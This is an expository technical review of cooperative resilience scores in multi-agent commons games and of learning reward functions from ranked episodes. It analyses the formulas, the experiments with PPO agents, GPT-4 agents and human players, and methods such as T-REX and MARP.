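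The first 500 steps, before the disruption, count in full whatever the agents did in them, so an indicator that drops to zero at step 500 and stays there still scores 0.5. If the disruption came at step 100, the same collapse would score 0.1, so scores from experiments with different timing are not comparable. The definition also includes anticipation and preparation, but these affect the score only if they make a difference after the disruption.

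Indicators that accumulate over time also react slowly. Suppose a group eats 100 apples in the first 500 steps and would have eaten another 100 in the second half without the disruption. If it eats nothing after step 500, its running total stays at 100 while the undisturbed total climbs from 100 to 200, averaging 150. The ratio is 0.67, and the score is 0.83. The group has stopped eating completely, but it scores almost the same as the group in the example above, which lost a quarter to a half of its apples.

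The last step combines the indicators with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$\rho=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/\rho_k}.$$

The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and one low score lowers it sharply. If a run with an early disruption has indicator scores of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.68 but the harmonic mean is 0.53. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.09 to the harmonic mean, while raising the 0.9 to 1.0 would add only 0.01. A group therefore cannot easily make up for severe inequality by leaving more apples on the tree.

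A late disruption weakens this protection. If the disruption comes halfway through the episode, no indicator can score below 0.5. A group that loses one of three indicators completely and keeps the other two at 1 still scores 0.75.

### Several disruptions in one episode

For a series of disruptions, the 2024 method scores a separate time window for each, then combines the scores in a way that rewards improvement. It averages two consecutive scores and multiplies the result by one plus the change between them. Scores of 0.6 and then 0.8 give 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while the reverse order gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With more than two disruptions, the calculation repeats until one number remains, and the method keeps the results between 0 and 1. This step represents the "transform" part of the definition, the idea that a resilient group learns from earlier shocks.

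This step may not work properly with the time weighting. If $t_d$ counts from the start of the episode, as the notation suggests, later disruptions get more credit for the time before them. Suppose disruptions at steps 50 and 250 each halve the indicator for 200 steps. The first window scores (50 + 100)/250 = 0.6 and the second (250 + 100)/450 = 0.78. The combined score is 0.81, higher than either, although the group handled both disruptions equally badly. Counting time from the start of each window would avoid this.

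The formulas printed in the 2025 and 2026 papers have no such step, although both studies used episodes with three disruptions.

### Two versions of the formula

The later papers also print a different formula for the two phases. Instead of dividing one area by the other, they integrate the ratio of the curves:

$$\mathrm{FP}_k=\int_{t_d}^{t_f}\frac{I(t)}{I_0(t)}\,dt,\qquad \mathrm{RP}_k=\int_{t_f}^{t_r}\frac{I(t)}{I_0(t)}\,dt,$$

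and then put FP and RP in the places of *F* and *G*. But an integral of a ratio over 400 steps already contains the 400 steps. Multiplying it by the length of the phase counts the length twice, so an undisturbed run no longer scores 1.

In the worked example, FP is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and RP is 0.75 × 400 = 300, so the score is

$$\frac{500+50\times 100+300\times 400}{1000}=125.5.$$

A run with no damage would score 170.5 if its nominal low point also fell at step 600. If the low point fell at step 750 instead, as it might by chance, the printed formula would give the run 125.5, the same score as the damaged run. The error would therefore matter even to a researcher who used the scores only for ranking.

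The researchers probably did not run the formula as printed. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues printed it in 2025 but wrote that a score of 1 means the group matched its baseline. In the 2026 paper's test with four agents, runs lasted at most 2,000 steps and the disruption came at step 300. The mean scores were between 0.27 and 0.89, but under the printed formula, a full-length run that matched its baseline would have scored above 700.

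Those results suggest that the researchers divided by time somewhere, but they could have used either the 2024 ratio of areas or the average of the step-by-step ratio. The two can disagree. Suppose the undisturbed stock is 10 apples for the first half of a phase and 2 for the second half, while the disturbed stock is 5 and then 4. The ratio of areas is 9/12, or 0.75, which means the group did worse than it did undisturbed. The step-by-step ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 means the group did better. The average ratio is especially sensitive when the undisturbed stock falls close to zero, as it often does in a commons.

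### The 2024 tests

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues first tried the score on Commons Harvest, using an open map from Melting Pot on which a tree vanishes once agents have eaten its last apple. They compared independent PPO agents with agents that ran on the language model GPT-4. The PPO agents trained for 769 episodes with no deliberate disruptions, and each received a reward of 1 for every apple it ate. The GPT-4 agents had no training in the game. They used a program that turned each agent's view into text, along with modules for memory, planning and reflection.

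In nine scenarios, the researchers removed apples once, twice or three times during the episode. Each apple disappeared with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but every surviving tree kept at least one. In three more scenarios, two bots that harvested unsustainably joined the group for a short, medium or long period.

Resilience mostly fell as apple removals became more frequent or more severe, and fell more steeply for the GPT-4 agents. But at the lowest removal probability, the PPO agents scored higher with three removals than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the part of the method that rewards improvement from one disruption to the next. The higher score might reflect real adaptation, but the extra credit for late disruptions could produce the same pattern. Their curves average only five episodes, so chance could also have contributed.

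The PPO agents generally did better when apples disappeared, while the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three bot scenarios. After the bots left, the PPO agents' stock of apples kept changing at the same rate as before, whereas the GPT-4 agents' stock moved back towards its undisturbed path. The researchers interpreted this as social adaptation by the GPT-4 agents. But the GPT-4 agents also tended to harvest quickly and showed a poor understanding of how their actions depleted the resource. Their higher score means they stayed closer to their own normal behaviour, which may have been worse for the apples.

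### When a group always does badly

The score compares a group with itself, so a group that always does badly can score well. Suppose one group keeps 12 apples standing when undisturbed and 9 after a disruption at step 500 of 1,000. Another group keeps 2 apples in both cases. The first group scores 0.875 and the second scores 1, although the first has more than four times as many apples after the disruption.

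The removal procedure makes such cases more likely. It always leaves one apple on each tree, so agents that have already eaten all but one apple on every tree lose nothing. If they have eaten the last apples too in both runs, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is undefined unless the researcher adds a rule for that case.

This problem matters less when researchers rank episodes from the same agents against the same undisturbed run, because every episode is then held to the same standard. It matters more when they compare agents with different training, since better training may also raise the undisturbed curve. A group's score can then fall even though the group has improved a great deal.

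To compare people and language models, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues replaced each group's own baseline with a shared one. For each indicator, they averaged each group's curve over five episodes, took the median over time, and used the median of the four groups' results as the shared baseline. For the two invented groups, which keep 12 and 2 apples, the shared baseline is 7. The first group now scores 1.14 and the second 0.64, which reverses their order.

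With the shared baseline, however, a group's score depends on which other groups are in the study. If two more groups that keep 2 apples joined the comparison, the median would drop to 2, and the first group's score would rise to 2.75 without any change in its behaviour. The score also no longer separates a group's response to disruption from its ordinary skill at managing apples, so a group can score highly because it was good at the game before the disruption.

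### People and language models

The 2025 study compared human players with GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. All groups played Commons Harvest with up to 64 apples on six trees. A bot harvested unsustainably throughout, and the researchers also used the same nine combinations of apple removals as in 2024.

Like the agents, the human players saw only their own surroundings. The researchers told them to collect as many apples as possible and explained how regrowth worked. In the communication condition, people sent ten-second voice messages and GPT-4 agents sent texts of up to 50 words. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents also answered 20 questions about what had happened and used the lessons in later ones.

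Human groups had higher resilience than GPT-4 groups across the disruption settings, even when the GPT-4 groups could communicate. Communication helped the human groups only modestly. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply as the disruptions got worse if they couldn't communicate. Communication kept their scores up in several intermediate scenarios, but the scores still dropped when removals were both frequent and severe.

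The separate indicators help explain the gap. People left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, while equality and satiation were similar for both groups. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people tended to leave the last apples alone and the GPT-4 agents tended to eat them.

Equality was slightly lower in groups that could communicate, probably because the players kept the greedy bot away from the apples. If so, the equality indicator lowered these groups' scores for protecting the resource. A reward inferred from such rankings might discourage agents from restraining one that overharvests.

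The researchers then gave human groups a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps instead of 250. They left out the GPT-4 groups, which had already exhausted the resource before the end of the shorter game. Human groups that could communicate had resilience scores above 0.79 in every scenario. Across the nine scenarios, around 60% of the trees survived, but the average stock was only about a quarter of the map's capacity. A group can therefore score high on resilience even when the map is fairly bare.

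Everyone played the nine scenarios in the same order, from mildest to harshest. Practice may therefore have hidden some of the harsher disruptions' effect on the human groups. The results also concern GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so they are better evidence about the measure than about today's language models.

### Multiplying efficiency by equality

A simpler score multiplies social metrics, for example efficiency by equality. It requires only each agent's total harvest, so there is no need to deliberately disrupt a run or compare it with an undisturbed one. Amartya Sen proposed essentially the same product in 1976 as a measure of national welfare, with average income in place of efficiency.

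With two agents, the total harvest multiplied by equality equals half the richer agent's harvest plus one and a half times the poorer agent's. One more apple therefore counts three times as much if the poorer agent gets it. In the toy commons, mutual restraint scores 5 and mutual grabbing scores 4. The outcome with one grabber also scores 4, because inequality cancels the benefit of its larger harvest. The product ranks restraint first, as a designer would want, but it also sets a trade-off between harvest and fairness that nobody explicitly chose.

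This product handles the hard case better than resilience does. On the same map and over episodes of the same length, a group that always harvests little gets a low score, even if its harvest is steady. But the product depends only on the final harvest totals, so agents that strip a healthy tree in the last 50 steps score higher than agents that leave it intact, provided they share the extra apples evenly.

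Cooperative resilience would only weakly reflect the loss, through its apples-left indicator. If the stock matched its undisturbed level until step 950 of 1,000 and then fell to zero, that indicator would still be 0.95. A designer who cares about what remains after the episode would need to measure the final stock directly or run longer episodes.

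## How is a reward function inferred from ranked episodes?

Each episode gets a single score at its end, but agents learn more easily from a reward at every step. To produce these per-step rewards, researchers use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour.

### The trouble with expert demonstrations

In the standard version, the researcher records an expert, such as a skilled driver, and searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible. A new agent can then train on that reward. This works only if the expert is good. If a driver brakes late because of slow reflexes, the method may infer a reward for braking late. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) points out that existing methods therefore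 cannot do much better than their demonstrators.

A common refinement allows for mistakes. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where *R*(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and *Z* is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every trajectory that could have happened. Bad trajectories can then occur, but good ones are exponentially more likely. Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to infer rewards for simulated robots and for a simulated school of fish. Nobody can add up every possible trajectory, so they had to estimate *Z* from samples.

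With several agents, it is also harder to define a good demonstration, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. The researcher has to assume some equilibrium, meaning a way in which the agents' policies fit together. A game can have many Nash equilibria, and each agent's environment changes as the others learn. These two problems make most existing imitation methods unusable with several agents, according to *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018).

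*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium for imperfectly rational agents. Each agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, where *Q* is the return it can expect from that action given the others' policies and λ measures how rational it is (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*). At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as λ grows its choices converge on its best response.

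A researcher who assumes the wrong equilibrium will infer the wrong reward. Suppose both agents in the toy commons take two apples, and each ends with 2. If the researcher assumes a Nash equilibrium, individual rewards explain this well, since grabbing is each agent's best reply. But if the researcher assumes that the agents are jointly maximising a group reward, the same behaviour implies that the group prefers 2 each to 2.5 each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, found this error in an earlier method for very large populations. The method treated the whole population as one decision-maker pursuing the average reward, which is valid only if the agents fully cooperate. It gives a biased reward when the agents are in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

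Even with the right assumption, the designer of a commons would only recover the individual reward that made the agents overharvest. To infer a better reward, the designer would need recordings of agents that already manage the resource well, and training such agents is the original problem. Haynam and colleagues could avoid this because they knew the true rewards of their test games. For one game, a grid world in which two agents collect gems, they trained the experts on the known reward and added shaping bonuses to help them learn.

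### Why rankings need neither assumption

A researcher can judge that one episode went better than another without knowing why the agents acted as they did, even if the agents were far from optimal and not in equilibrium. *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), which describes the same method as *Learning Incentive Structures*, ranked 500 episodes of agents that moved at random. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would learn nothing from such data, because the simplest reward that makes random movement optimal is zero everywhere. Brown and colleagues note that a zero reward makes any demonstration look optimal, and that a single pair of unequally ranked episodes rules it out.

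The method instead assumes that the ranking reflects what the designer wants, and that some reward for individual states, summed over each episode, reproduces the ranking. The second assumption is far from guaranteed for a score as complex as cooperative resilience.

The approach comes from work with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short trajectory segments and asked which they preferred. Agents trained on a reward function learned from the answers could play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. But they had to keep answering while the agent trained.

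Brown and colleagues removed that requirement with T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which learns from a fixed set of ranked episodes. For most of their eight Atari games, they saved a PPO agent at intervals during its training and recorded 12 full episodes in total. They ranked these by true score, trained a neural network on the ranking with the score hidden from the screen, and then trained a new PPO agent on the network's reward. The new agent beat the best ranked episode in seven of the eight games:

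| Game | Best ranked episode | Average after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

This is encouraging for a commons, where a designer may have only mediocre episodes to rank, but the results in two of the games are reasons for caution. The agent scored zero in Hero, probably because the learned reward did not extrapolate well to a more complex game. In Q*bert, a good final score was not proof of a good reward. The agent did very well even though the learned reward matched the true one poorly outside the ranked episodes. It had learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

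Brown and colleagues also tested how accurate the ranking must be. In a simulated hopping task, they swapped neighbouring episodes in the ranking and found that the method tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid workers ranked the Atari episodes from videos, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. The new agents still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

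For the robot tasks, they also replaced the ranking with the order in which the PPO agent had produced the episodes, assuming that later ones are better. That mostly worked. It would be a poor idea in the commons game, where training on individual rewards leads to collapses, because it would rank those later collapses above the early episodes in which the apples survived.

*MA-TREX* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to several agents. Its network takes the state of the whole game and gives one reward to the team. After the agents have trained on this reward, the researchers rank some of the new episodes, update the network, and train the agents again. Each later round needs a third as many new episodes as the first. On several simulated collaborative tasks, such as spreading out to cover three targets without colliding, agents trained this way did better than the demonstrators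 and soon matched agents trained on the true reward. No agent had anything to gain by letting the team down, so these tasks did not test whether the method can overcome a social dilemma.

### The two objectives

Let *R*(*s*; θ) be the reward for state *s*, where θ stands for the numbers to learn, and let *R*(τ) be the sum of these rewards over a trajectory τ. For a preference pair in which trajectory *i* is better than trajectory *j*, define the gap between their total rewards:

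$$\Delta_{ij}=R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j).$$

A positive gap means that the reward function orders the pair correctly. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried two ways of making the gaps positive.

Margin-based learning uses the hinge loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(i,j)}\max\left(0,\ \delta_{ij}-\Delta_{ij}\right).$$

The loss for a pair is zero once its gap reaches the margin $\delta_{ij}$, and below that it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The margin can be 1 for every pair or the difference between the two episodes' resilience scores. A margin is necessary because without one, a reward of zero everywhere would have zero loss.

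The size of a fixed margin is arbitrary, because using 10 instead of 1 only makes the best-fitting linear rewards ten times larger. Margins proportional to the difference in scores add information about how much better one episode is than another. For example, the required margin between episodes that scored 0.9 and 0.4 is five times the margin between episodes that scored 0.9 and 0.8.

Probabilistic learning treats each label as a noisy choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers trajectory *i* is

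$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_{ij}}}.$$

The researcher then picks the θ that makes the observed labels most likely, which is the same as minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all pairs:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(i,j)}\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta_{ij}}\right).$$

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that Christiano and colleagues used this model of preferences. Brown and colleagues also used it. More recently, *TROFI* (2025) applies it to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It ranks some of the trajectories, infers a reward function from the rankings, and uses that function to label every state in the dataset.

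The formula has the same exponentials as the model of a fallible expert, but comparing two trajectories eliminates *Z*. It cancels when one trajectory's probability is divided by the sum of the two, so nobody has to estimate a sum over all possible trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe the remaining problem as binary classification, which needs no access to the simulator while the reward is being fitted.

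Both objectives are convex if the reward is linear in θ, that is, a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Each gap is then linear in the weights, and both the hinge and the logarithm above are convex functions of the gap. Convexity ensures that any local minimum an optimiser finds is also a global minimum. This is not guaranteed if the reward is a neural network, and two training runs on the same ranking can end with different rewards.

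Convexity does not guarantee a single answer or even a finite one. Under the hinge loss, every set of weights that meets all the margins is equally good. Under Bradley–Terry, if some weights order every pair correctly, scaling them up always makes every label more probable, so the weights keep growing unless the researcher stops the training or penalizes large weights.

### One update by hand

For example, a reward might have two features, $R(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+w_2\phi_2(s)$, where $\phi_1$ measures how many apples are present and $\phi_2$ measures how closely the agents crowd together. If the features, summed over each episode and rescaled, are (12, 3) for the better episode and (5, 6) for the worse, the difference is *d* = (7, −3).

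With starting weights of (0.1, 0), the better episode has a total reward of 1.2 and the worse one 0.5. These weights already rank the two episodes correctly, but the gap of 0.7 gives the correct preference a Bradley–Terry probability of only $1/(1+e^{-0.7})=0.67$.

The gradient of the loss for this pair is −(1 − *P*)*d*, so a gradient step of size 0.1 gives

$$w\leftarrow(0.1,\,0)+0.1\times0.33\times(7,\,-3)\approx(0.33,\,-0.10).$$

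The weight on standing apples rises because the better episode had more of them. The weight on crowding becomes negative. The gap is now 2.6, and the probability *P* is 0.93. A second step would be about a fifth as large, since 1 − *P* has fallen from 0.33 to 0.07. It would raise the probability to 0.95.

With a fixed margin of 1, the hinge loss for the same starting weights is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Its gradient is −*d* while the gap is below the margin, so the same step size moves the weights to (0.8, −0.3) and the gap to 6.5. A step size about a twentieth as large would have been enough to reach the margin. The pair then has no effect on the weights unless updates from other pairs reduce its gap to below 1 again.

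If the margin is the difference in scores, the result depends on what the scores were. For scores of 0.85 and 0.55 the margin is 0.3. The gap of 0.7 already exceeds it, so the weights don't move:

| Objective | Loss before | Weights after one step | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.40 | (0.33, −0.10) | 2.6 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 0.30 | (0.80, −0.30) | 6.5 |
| Hinge, margin 0.3 | 0 | (0.10, 0) | 0.7 |

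Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the probabilistic objective copes better with noisy rankings because its gradient changes smoothly. The formulas support this only in part. When the current weights strongly contradict a pair's ranking, 1 − *P* is close to 1, so a mislabelled pair can shift the weights about as much under Bradley–Terry as under the hinge loss. The two differ mainly for pairs already in the right order. Bradley–Terry keeps widening the gap between them, by smaller and smaller amounts, while the hinge loss stops once the gap reaches the margin.

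Bradley–Terry also ignores the size of the difference in scores. Two episodes with scores of 0.85 and 0.84 get the same label as two with scores of 0.85 and 0.10, although the first difference may be due only to where the apples happened to regrow.

### What the reward can depend on

The researcher also has to choose which facts about the state to use as inputs to the reward function. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried three options on their 8 × 8 grid with two agents.

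The first option is a short list of hand-made features, each with a learned weight. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used six: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to its nearest apple, the difference between those two distances, and the density of apples around each agent. With a constant term, there are only seven numbers to learn, and a researcher can read the result. The drawback is that a person has to know beforehand what matters. The researchers acknowledge that this option is the least general and depends most on expert knowledge. They add that the features do not produce good behaviour without weights learned from the ranking.

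None of the six features records how much each agent has eaten, but three of the four kinds of indicator in the resilience score (consumption, equality and hunger) depend on past eating. If one agent has taken 30 apples and the other none, the learned reward is the same as if each had taken 15, provided the apples and the agents are now in the same places. The reward can therefore encourage equality only indirectly, for instance by favouring states where both agents are near apples.

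The second option is a linear function of the raw state, which requires no feature design. If the state has one indicator per square for an apple and one per square for each agent, or 192 numbers in all, a linear reward can count apples and give extra value to certain trees or squares. But it cannot represent whether an agent is next to an apple, because that depends on both positions together. The value it gives to an agent being on a particular square is the same whether the apples nearby are ripe or gone.

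A neural network, the third option, can represent such combinations, but it is harder to train because it has many more parameters and its loss is not convex. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose a reward built on the hand-made features. They attributed the weaker results of the other two to a shortage of data, calling them "likely underpowered rather than fundamentally flawed". That explanation is plausible, at least for the network, but more data would not remove the limit on what the linear model can express.

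T-REX needed far fewer episodes, only 12 per Atari game, because it cut them into snippets. Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, each between 50 and 100 observations long, and labeled each pair according to how the full episodes were ranked. This creates many training examples but also many wrong labels, since a snippet from the lower-ranked episode can show better play than the one it is paired with. Snippets did not work at all in Enduro, so the researchers used full episodes with some of the frames removed instead.

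Brown and colleagues never let the snippet from the better episode start earlier than the snippet from the worse one, because players have usually made more progress later in an Atari game. This rule can mislead the network in a commons, where there are often fewer apples later in the episode. Suppose the stock falls steadily from 16 to 8 apples over 1,000 steps in the better episode and from 16 to 2 in the worse. A snippet from step 800 of the better episode has about 10 apples, and a snippet from step 100 of the worse one has about 15. The rule allows this pair, which would teach the network that 10 apples are better than 15.

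Resilience scores cause another problem because they give full credit for the time before the disruption, so the label has no direct connection with snippets from that period. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues avoid both problems because their objectives sum the reward over full episodes, but this leaves only 500 training examples.

### Which pairs to compare

Five hundred ranked episodes form 124,750 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of episodes, so doubling the number of episodes quadruples the work if the researcher uses every pair. The pairs aren't independent, because all their labels come from the same 500 scores. The number of pairs can therefore overstate the amount of data.

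Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose pairs of episodes at random, from neighbours in the ranking, or by a mix of the two. These three methods, each used with two kinds of margin, give six versions of the hinge objective. The probabilistic objective has three versions. They tried all nine with each of the three reward models, for a total of 27 combinations.

Most randomly chosen pairs of episodes are easy to rank. If the scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, two random episodes differ by 0.17 on average, and only one random pair in 250 is adjacent in the ranking. The reward function therefore learns the broad difference between good and bad episodes but is trained on few close cases.

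A researcher could instead train on only the 499 neighbouring pairs. A reward function that orders all of them correctly also orders all 500 episodes correctly, because each episode's total reward is a single number. But neighbours differ by only 0.001 on average in this example, which may well be chance. If two neighbours are swapped by mistake, one label in 499 is wrong, compared with one in 124,750 when the researcher uses all pairs. Brown and colleagues measured tolerance for errors using the fraction of wrong labels among all pairs, so their result gives little evidence that training on neighbours alone would be as tolerant.

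The effect of the margin also depends on which pairs are compared. A fixed margin of 1 between all neighbours requires the best episode to beat the worst by at least 499, and it treats every step in the ranking as equal, however close the scores. Margins equal to the score differences between neighbours add up to 0.5, the true difference between the best and worst scores. Random pairs with a fixed margin require a gap between these two values, because they rarely include neighbours.

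When people compare episodes, choosing the pairs well saves their time. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports. A formula that scores whole episodes can label any pair with almost no extra computation once the scores exist. Most of the computation goes into producing the episodes, particularly as each resilience score needs an undisturbed run for comparison. Variation between models' predictions might therefore be more useful for deciding which new episodes to simulate, though the 2026 study used a single batch.

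### Different rewards, same ranking

Wälchli and colleagues note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a long-known difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable, because the data narrow down the candidates without determining a single one. Rankings rule out many reward functions, including the zero reward, but a great many remain.

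Here is a small case. A patch can be full, half full or empty. In the better of two episodes it is full, full and then half full, and in the worse it is full, half full and then empty. All of these rewards put the episodes in the right order:

| Reward for full, half full, empty | Better episode | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0, 0, −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 3, −1 | 3 | 2 |

Agents trained on the first reward would try to keep the patch full. The second gives them no reason to protect the patch until it is almost empty, and the third rewards them for keeping it half full. More episodes would eliminate some of these rewards. For example, an episode in which the patch stays full throughout, ranked above the other two, would rule out the third. But if the agents that produced the data never kept the patch full, collecting more of their episodes would not help.

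Features that vary together cause the same problem. In the worked update, the better episode had both more apples and less crowding. Weights of (0.33, 0) explain the preference by apples alone, weights of (0, −0.77) explain it by crowding alone, and both give it a probability of 0.91. An agent trained on the first weights would protect the apples, while an agent trained on the second would keep away from the other agent and might strip its own half of the map. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs a pair in which, for example, the better episode has more apples but also more crowding.

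The learned weights are hard to interpret, partly because several of the six hand-made features overlap. An agent in a dense cluster is usually also close to an apple, so the fit can shift weight between density and proximity with little effect on the ranking. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues warn against treating the weights as absolute measures of importance, but they do interpret the signs. They read the large positive weights on proximity and density as encouragement to stay in productive areas. However, they define the proximity features as distances to the nearest apple. If the program used raw distances, a positive weight would encourage agents to stay away from apples, so the interpretation depends on how they coded the feature.

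Rankings also don't determine when rewards occur within an episode. Without discounting, potential-based shaping changes an episode's total reward only through its first and last states. If these states are the same in every episode, the ranking is the same with or without shaping. But it can matter a lot for learning whether an agent is penalized for the loss of an apple immediately or 300 steps later.

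Finally, a ranking does not determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying the learned reward by ten preserves every preference, and an agent trained on that reward alone would still have the same best policy. The scale matters once a designer adds the learned reward to an individual one, as in a hybrid reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 between the total rewards of two episodes already gives a 0.993 probability that the higher one is preferred. Over 1,000 steps, that gap averages 0.005 per step, so one apple worth 1 to the agent would count as much as 200 steps in the better kind of state. If the fit had continued until the gap was 50, the apple would count as much as only 20 steps. The balance between selfish and collective rewards therefore depends partly on when the researcher stopped the optimiser.

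In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues controlled the scale of the learned reward by passing each step's reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1. This preserves the order of states but can change the order of episodes. An episode with rewards of 4 and −1 totals 3 and one with rewards of 1 and 1 totals 2, but after the sigmoid the totals are 1.25 and 1.46. Wälchli and colleagues also bounded their reward, between −0.5 and 0.5. In a simulated walking task, their agent reached the highest total the learned reward allowed, 500 over 1,000 steps, but earned only 65% of the return available under the true reward. It could not raise its score under the learned reward any further, although it still walked much worse than the demonstrator.

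### A constant that rewards survival

Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step raises the total of a *T*-step episode by *cT*. If both episodes in a pair have the same length, the constant cancels and doesn't affect either objective. It still affects later training if the agents play a game that ends when the apples run out.

Suppose a careful group earns 0.2 per step for 1,000 steps, and a greedy group earns 0.9 per step but eats the last apple after 300, which ends the episode:

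| Constant added per step | Careful group's total | Greedy group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 420 |
| −1 | −800 | −30 |

Any constant above 0.1 makes the careful policy better. With a constant of −1, every additional step reduces the group's total reward, and the quickest way to stop the losses is to finish off the apples. All three versions fit a ranking of episodes of the same length equally well.

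The linear reward of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues contains such a constant, *b*. They describe their ranked episodes as lasting 1,000 steps each. If all of them did, the ranking has no influence on *b*, which keeps its initial value. If some ended early because the random agents ate everything, *b* can be learned from the difference in length. It would probably become positive, because a group that runs out of apples tends to score badly. The sigmoid in the Atari experiments has a similar effect to a positive *b*, because it makes every step's reward positive. In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured longer games without a clear winner. They attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations, though the sigmoid would also have rewarded the agent for making the game last.

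A survival bonus may be acceptable in a commons, where avoiding collapse is much of what a designer wants, but it makes it harder to know why agents trained on a learned reward leave the last apple alone. They may have learned something about managing the patch from the ranking, or they may only be keeping the episode going. Training agents on the individual reward plus a constant for each step would help separate these explanations. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared their agents with a random policy and with PPO and QMIX agents rewarded for eating apples, none of which received a reward just for lasting another step.

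## Can one learned reward guide agents who see only part of the world?

A reward inferred from ranked episodes has to guide individual actions, but the ranking applies to the whole group. With five agents and 1,000 steps, one score covers 5,000 actions, most of which had little effect on it. The two agents in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* could see the whole grid, but in the standard commons game, an agent sees only the squares around it. It has to decide whether to eat an apple without knowing how many are left elsewhere.

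Caftory and colleagues tested whether a single learned reward can work under these conditions. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), trains one neural network that takes an agent's local view and action as input and outputs that agent's reward for the step. All the agents get their rewards from this network, but each learns its own policy.

### How Multi-Agent Reward Prediction works

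In each training cycle, five agents play an episode, a program computes a social metric such as efficiency, and a buffer stores the episode with its score. Each agent then uses PPO to increase the total reward the network predicts for it. The agents never receive the social metric directly. The network learns from pairs of stored episodes.

Let $\hat r(o,a)$ be the predicted reward for observation *o* and action *a*. The Bradley–Terry model again turns the difference between two sequences' total rewards into a probability that one is better. If *x* comes from the higher-scoring episode and *y* from the lower-scoring one, the loss is

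$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(x,y)}\delta_{xy}\,\log P(x\succ y).$$

The weight $\delta_{xy}$ grows with the difference between the two scores, which plain Bradley–Terry labels ignore. Caftory and colleagues describe the weights as proportional to this difference but compute them with a softmax, which is exponential. In a batch of four pairs with score gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, proportional weights would give the last pair half of the total, while standardising the gaps and applying a softmax gives it around 70%. The network therefore learns mostly from the pairs with the largest gaps in each batch. This makes it less sensitive to near-ties decided by chance, but it also learns less from close comparisons.

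After 50 episodes, the network starts learning, making 50 updates on 64 pairs each for every 1,000 environment steps. The agents keep adding episodes to the buffer, which holds up to 5,000, so the ranking comes to include behaviour that random agents would almost never produce.

### Two ways of applying one label

Caftory and colleagues compared two training modes. Joint-Episode joins all the agents' trajectories into one long sequence, so the network learns to give the better episode the higher total reward across the group. Local-Trajectory compares one agent's trajectory from each episode and gives the pair the same label as the episodes they came from. In both modes, the trained network rewards one agent at a time.

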